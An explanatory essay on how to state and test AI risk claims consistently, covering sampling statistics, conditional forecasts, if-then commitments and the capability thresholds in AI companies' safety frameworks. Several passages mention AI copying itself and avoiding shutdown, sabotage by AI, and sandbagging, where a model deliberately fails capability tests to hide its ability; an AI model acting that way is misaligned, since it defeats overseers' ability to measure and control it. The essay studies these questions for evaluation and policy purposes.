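All the figures that follow are invented. Researchers draw 60 authors at random and judge 15 of them inconsistent, a rate of 25%. The true rate among all such authors could be higher or lower, because another draw would have produced a different 60. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the rate in the sample, n is the number of authors and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

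(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.25 and n = 60, the interval for the share of authors with this fault runs from about 16% to 37%. People could reasonably disagree about whether 16% counts as common.

The rate also depends on which authors are counted. If 20 of the 60 authors never promised a large benefit, they could not have committed the simple version of the fault. If all 15 inconsistent authors are among the other 40, the rate is 15/40, or 37.5%, for that group and 15/60, or 25%, for all authors. A study should report both.

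The interval does not account for mistakes by the judges. In this table, each judge calls 15 authors inconsistent, but they disagree about which 15.

| | Second judge: inconsistent | Second judge: not inconsistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge: inconsistent | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| First judge: not inconsistent | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 15 | 45 | 60 |

They agree on 50 of the 60 authors, or 83%. This sounds impressive, but they would often agree even if they assigned their verdicts at random. Each judge calls a quarter of the authors inconsistent, so by chance they would agree on 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far the judges improve on chance. It is 0 if they do no better than chance and 1 if they always agree:

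κ = (0.833 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.56

The two judges agree mostly on authors whom neither calls inconsistent. Both call 10 authors inconsistent, and only one judge does so for another 10. The rate is 17% if the study counts only the first 10 and 33% if it counts all 20. The judges would need to discuss the 10 disputed cases and publish their reasons, so that readers could see whether the judges disagreed about what the authors meant or about the linking premise.

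Comparing dismissals with warnings takes even more authors. If the judges find 15 of 60 dismissive authors (25%) and 9 of 60 authors who warn of AI risk (15%) inconsistent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 24 percentage points, so inconsistency might be slightly more common among those who warn. With 240 authors in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from about 3 to 17 points, which would be reasonable evidence that dismissive authors contradict themselves more often.

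## How can a risk claim be stated so that inconsistency can be tested?

Andreessen complained that people who predict extinction from AI offer no testable hypothesis, and he asked how anyone would know when AI was entering a danger zone.

The complaint and the question are fair, but they apply equally to people who dismiss the risk. Nobody can confirm a prediction of extinction by waiting, because no one would be left to record it. A century of survival would not refute a forecaster who put the chance of extinction at 10%, since she expected survival too.

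A risk claim is easier to test if it is conditional, in the form "if AI can do X by date T under conditions D, then the chance of harm Y is p". Before anyone comes to harm, researchers can check whether AI can do X, which answers Andreessen's question about the danger zone. Readers can also compare the claim with the benefits the same author promises from AI.

The probability p is harder to check, because refuting a figure such as 10% takes a record of many forecasts rather than a single event. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 20 unrelated harms, and six of them happen. If 10% were right for each, six or more would happen only about 1% of the time, so her figures were probably too low. Nobody can build such a record for extinction. A conditional claim about extinction lets people test the steps that lead towards it, but not the last one.

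### Rewriting two vague sentences

An alarmed author might write, "AI is going to let terrorists kill huge numbers of people." Her sentence has no date, and it doesn't specify what AI would have to do or how likely the result is. A conditional version could read:

"Suppose that by the end of 2030 anyone can use a particular AI model, and that with its safeguards off, people with a science degree but no relevant experience could follow its guidance and succeed in at least 10% of their attempts to make and release a dangerous virus. If the developer releases the model with safeguards on, there is a 20% chance that an attack made with its help kills more than 10,000 people by the end of 2035."

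The rewritten claim is awkward, but each part adds information. The ability is what the model could do without safeguards, and the conditions describe how people use it in practice.

A dismissive author might write, "AI is only software, so all this talk of plagues is hysteria." If he means that safeguards and the police will stop attackers, he can adopt the same conditional claim and change 20% to 0.1%, so that the two authors disagree only about that number.

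But he may mean that AI will never be able to give such guidance. In that case he should keep the 20% and put a low probability, say 1%, on the "if" part. His overall estimate of this kind of attack is then 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 0.2%. His original sentence could be read either way. Both versions make the risk small, but only the one that denies the ability could conflict with a promise that AI will soon run whole laboratories.

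The template suits sudden disasters better than slow ones. If AI gradually made people worse at thinking for themselves, for example, there might be no date on which the harm began. Similarly, Karnofsky (2024) thinks the rules for AI companies discussed in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* are a poor fit for risks that build up over many small incidents.

### How to make the "if" part observable

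Karnofsky writes about if-then commitments, in which a developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not ready. He calls the triggering capability a tripwire. These commitments are promises rather than forecasts, but like conditional risk claims, they fail if nobody can tell whether the "if" part has come true, so his work on tripwires is useful for both. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023. He is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

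His main example is an AI that can advise someone who wants to make a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests that the AI crosses the tripwire if that person would have a substantial chance of success with its help, for instance more than 10%. He assumes the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise.

Karnofsky then describes ways to test this, starting with an ideal experiment that nobody could run. Researchers would ask determined novices to make and release a real weapon, giving some the AI and the rest only textbooks and search engines. A safer version would use a harmless substitute that presents similar difficulties in the laboratory. Researchers could also have a human expert play the part of a future AI over a messaging service. This would show where novices get stuck and produce conversations that researchers could turn into quick tests,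 though it would not measure any existing model. The cheapest method, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

The comparison group matters as much as the success rate. Suppose that 15% of novices succeed with the AI and 14% succeed without it. That rate passes the 10% mark, but the AI has hardly helped them. If 15% succeed with it and 1% without it, most of their success is due to the AI. A conditional claim should specify whether it is about what people can do with AI or how much AI adds to their success.

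A simple test can more easily rule out an ability than establish one. A model that knows less biology than a student is unlikely to be a good adviser on biological weapons, but one that answers every question on the test correctly might still be unable to work out from a photograph why an experiment went wrong. Karnofsky therefore recommends leaving a buffer, so that developers add protections when tests suggest the tripwire is near.

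The condition also has to be one that would change people's minds. In the adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues asked sceptics and concerned participants to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Theoretical arguments mostly didn't move the sceptics, but they would raise their estimates after a real demonstration, and the concerned participants would worry less if years went by without one.

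Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that answering even this question would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many other AI abilities, which people often argue about, would be expected to narrow it even less. Forecasters also need to know which ways of avoiding shutdown would count, which the wording leaves unclear. An AI might rent space for spare copies from several cloud companies, or break into a secure computing centre, which is much harder.

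### Thresholds that AI companies use

AI companies have written their own "if" parts in safety frameworks that link levels of capability to protections. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, which Karnofsky describes, uses Critical Capability Levels.

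| Source and area | What the threshold measures | Where it stays vague |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, weapons of mass destruction | A novice's chance of success with an AI adviser | How much damage counts as catastrophic |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Whether AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | How much help is significant |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | Whether AI can replace the rare specialist that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | How to establish this without letting a team try |
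| Anthropic, sabotage by AI | Whether AI with wide access could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | What counts as a moderate ability to act alone and deceive |
| Anthropic, AI research | Whether AI can replace all the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of progress | How much of any speed-up is due to AI |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts develop new ones, or does all the work itself | How much help is meaningful |
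| OpenAI, cybersecurity | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carries out new kinds of attack by itself | How many systems, and how well protected |
| OpenAI, AI research | High: is worth a good engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: outdoes human scientists, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 | How to value the assistant |
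| Google DeepMind (2024), several areas | The level at which a model may pose severe risks | Which protections each level requires |

Thresholds with similar names can cover different capabilities. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers making and using them, while OpenAI's High threshold covers only making them. A model that could help a novice make a weapon but not use it might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

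The companies also differ over how fast AI research has to become. Anthropic requires the rate of progress to double, which it defines as two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and programs that are three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase. Doubling the rate would therefore mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a single year. OpenAI measures the time between model generations, which would have to fall to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and stay there for several months. If AI tripled the pace of research, that could meet Anthropic's measure but not OpenAI's, although OpenAI's threshold also has an alternative test. A forecast that "AI will automate AI research by 2028" could therefore come true by one company's definition but not the other's.

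Some details of OpenAI's approach are worth copying. OpenAI measures the help a novice gets from AI against the help they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The fixed date keeps a series of small gains from hiding a large one. If each of five new models raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over the last, no single model seems to matter much, but together they add ten points. OpenAI also defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. That definition would work well as the Y in a conditional claim.

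The frameworks also show how a company can openly change its reason for saying AI is safe without contradicting itself, since it is not treating AI as weak and strong at the same time. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had so far been confident its models were safe to release because of their limitations, but that models would soon be too capable for this. Anthropic similarly expects that the case that AI will not carry out sabotage may at first rely heavily on what AI cannot do, and would later need evidence that AI has no tendency to deceive people, along with monitoring and limits on access.

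The framework still has large gaps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says the framework gives no details of the tests that OpenAI will use. OpenAI also announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with persuasion outside the framework. The framework therefore has no threshold for persuasion, one of the fields in which benefit and harm most clearly depend on the same skill.

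### A questionnaire for one person

Researchers can test whether someone's assumptions are consistent by asking for the chance of a benefit and a matching harm in separate steps. In this medical version, every question covers all the world's AI systems up to the end of 2035, and questions about ability assume that safeguards are off.

1. What is the chance that doctors are prescribing at least five medicines that AI developed from first idea to finished product, with people only supervising?
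2. What is the chance that AI can direct all the laboratory work needed to develop a new medicine?
3. What is the chance that AI can guide a science graduate with no relevant experience through making and releasing a dangerous virus?
4. Suppose that AI can direct the laboratory work for a new medicine. What is the chance that it can also guide the graduate?
5. Suppose that AI can guide the graduate. What is the chance that an attack made with such guidance kills more than 10,000 people?
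6. What is the chance, overall, that such an attack happens?

The table gives two invented sets of answers.

| Question | Coherent answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 50% | 60% |
| Ability that the benefit needs | 70% | 80% |
| Harmful ability | 50% | 5% |
| Harmful ability, supposing AI has the ability that the benefit needs | 60% | 60% |
| Harm, supposing AI has the harmful ability | 2% | 2% |
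| Harm overall | 1% | 0.1% |

In the coherent set, the benefit is no more likely than the ability it needs. By the probability bound, the chance of the harmful ability must be between 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% and 42% + 30% = 72%, and the answer of 50% is within that range. The overall risk also matches the other answers, since 0.5 × 0.02 = 1%. This person can consistently expect a great deal from AI, give it an even chance of having the harmful ability, and still think the risk of disaster is low.

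In the incoherent set, the answers about the laboratory imply that the chance of the harmful ability is at least 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, but the person gives 5%. A reader who checked only the answers about harm would miss this, because those answers are consistent with each other (0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%).

The person could make her estimates consistent in several ways. She could raise the probability of the harmful ability to 48%, which would bring the overall risk to at least 0.96%, nearly ten times her original figure. She could keep that probability at 5% and estimate that an AI able to run the laboratory has at most a 6.25% chance of being able to guide the graduate. Or she could keep both the 5% and the 60% link, and lower the chance that AI can direct the laboratory work to about 8% or less. She would then also have to lower her expectations of new medicines. Her answers don't establish which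 revision is right, but her choice would show which assumption she holds least firmly.

Small discrepancies don't matter much, because people round their answers. Someone who gave 40% where the bound requires 42% has probably just chosen a round number.

Researchers should randomize the order of the questions. Half the participants could start with the question about medicines and half with the one about the virus. Comparing the two groups would show whether thinking about a benefit first leads people to give lower figures for the harmful ability.

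### Checking that conditional forecasts add up

A similar check applies to anyone who names an event that would change her mind. Let C be the event and Y the harm. Her present estimate has to be the average of what she would think in each case, weighted by how likely each case is:

P(Y) = P(C) × P(Y|C) + P(not C) × P(Y|not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical people, who each consider a different event and give it a 20% chance. The first is concerned about AI and would be reassured by her event. She would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it did not, so her present estimate should be 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The second is a sceptic who would be alarmed by his event. He would put the risk at 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it did not, so his present estimate should be 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1%.

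If one result would raise your estimate of a risk, the opposite result has to lower it. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that researchers will demonstrate a dangerous ability by 2030. He says he would raise his estimate to 3% if they did, but keep it at 1% if they didn't. His present estimate should then be 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.4%, not 1%. For 1% to be consistent with rising to 3% after a demonstration, he would have to lower his estimate to 0.5% if there were none.

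People who warn of AI risk can fail the same check, for example by treating every alarming test result as evidence of danger and every reassuring one as meaningless. They may have a reason to treat the results unequally, since a model might hide what it can do. But a reassuring result should still count as weak evidence of safety, unless they think a dangerous model would be just as likely as a safe one to produce it.

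There is little direct evidence on whether people give coherent conditional forecasts about AI. Group medians can't settle the question, because they may be inconsistent even when each person's answers are consistent. Research on other subjects gives some reason to expect mistakes. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would also suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

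The added detail apparently made the story easier to believe. Conditional risk claims are also detailed, so writing them could make harms seem more likely than they are. A detailed promise about medicine could likewise make benefits seem too likely. Researchers could test for this by asking some people how likely deaths are from any AI-assisted attack and others how likely they are from one particular kind.

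### What can go wrong

People may change the "if" part of a risk claim as AI gets close to meeting it. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported in its record of policy changes that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. Later that month, it adopted a new threshold of compressing two years of progress into one. After readers pointed out that the wording was unclear, the company specified in April that it meant double the progress in AI's abilities, not double the productivity of researchers.

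Anthropic revised the threshold again in July to make clear that a model would not cross it if AI were only making up for a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI tools restore the old pace, then AI has doubled the speed of research. But the threshold remains uncrossed because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that progress might then continue steadily instead of accelerating. The company admits that the threshold has been hard to define, and it publishes the changes, so they don't prove bad faith. But a March forecast that AI would cross this threshold by 2028 could now be right under the old wording and wrong under the new one. Forecasters should keep the original wording and record the result under both.

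With its Astra model, by contrast, OpenAI announced on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. By August 18 it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The timing looked bad, but on September 1 OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

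The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, so OpenAI had to write new rules at some point. The wording still differs slightly, since the 2025 threshold refers to exploits of all severity levels that a model develops "without human intervention", while the September announcement describes a model that works without a person guiding each step. OpenAI may only have been restating a technical rule in plain language, but a forecaster could reasonably ask which version counts.

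The protections can change as well. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace. Anyone who estimated low harm because they expected developers to pause now has to reconsider that estimate, because the conditions of use have changed.

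*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes to counter shifting standards by acting on the conditions that people would have written a few years ago. One such condition is that developers should pause if AI shows what looks like deceptive behaviour, and the post argues that AI has already done so. The proposal is a useful reminder of how far standards can move, but it is a weak test. Nobody can be sure what people would have written in 2020, and it is easy to pick conditions in hindsight that AI has since met, so a condition with a publication date is much better evidence.

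Readers may also mistake a conditional claim for a prediction that its condition will be met. If someone estimates a 20% chance of an attack if AI could guide a novice, but only a 5% chance that AI will be able to, she puts the chance of both at 1%. Sceptics sometimes resist conditional questions because they fear conceding that the danger is near, but Karnofsky argues that people who expect a capability soon and people who never expect it can both accept a commitment about what to do if it arrives. The first group will expect to need protections before long, and the second will expect to do little more than run some tests.

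A conditional probability also doesn't imply that one thing causes the other. If METR reported that AI can avoid shutdown, a sceptic might triple their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The report would be evidence of an ability that AI already had, but it would not cause a catastrophe.

The test may also measure the wrong ability. A model may pass because it memorised the answers from its training data, or fail because the testers prompted it poorly or gave it too few tools. It may also fail deliberately, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI plans either to find a way to draw out the model's real ability or to assume the highest level that the evidence allows. A conditional claim should therefore name the test and the tools in advance, and a low score should count as weak evidence if the model had a reason to hide its ability.

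Some people refuse the hypothetical because they think AI will never have the ability in question. This is logically defensible if they give the ability a probability of exactly zero. The probability of an outcome given the ability is the probability of both divided by the probability of the ability, so it is undefined when the ability has probability zero. But few people who say "never" would bet everything they own on it. An interviewer can ask whether they think the chance is below one in a thousand, or describe a published test result and ask how they would respond to it. If they still decline, the interviewer should record that they gave no answer, since refusing a question is not a contradiction.

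The last difficulty is that a person who notices that the questionnaire will check her answers arithmetically can adjust them until they pass, without changing what she believes. She might lower the link between the two abilities from 60% to 6% only to make her numbers consistent. Researchers can make this harder by asking about benefits and harms a week apart, and by asking for a reason with each number. They can then ask the same questions about a different field. Someone who really thinks that skill in medicine is separate from skill with viruses should be able to explain the difference and predict the result of each test before anyone runs it.
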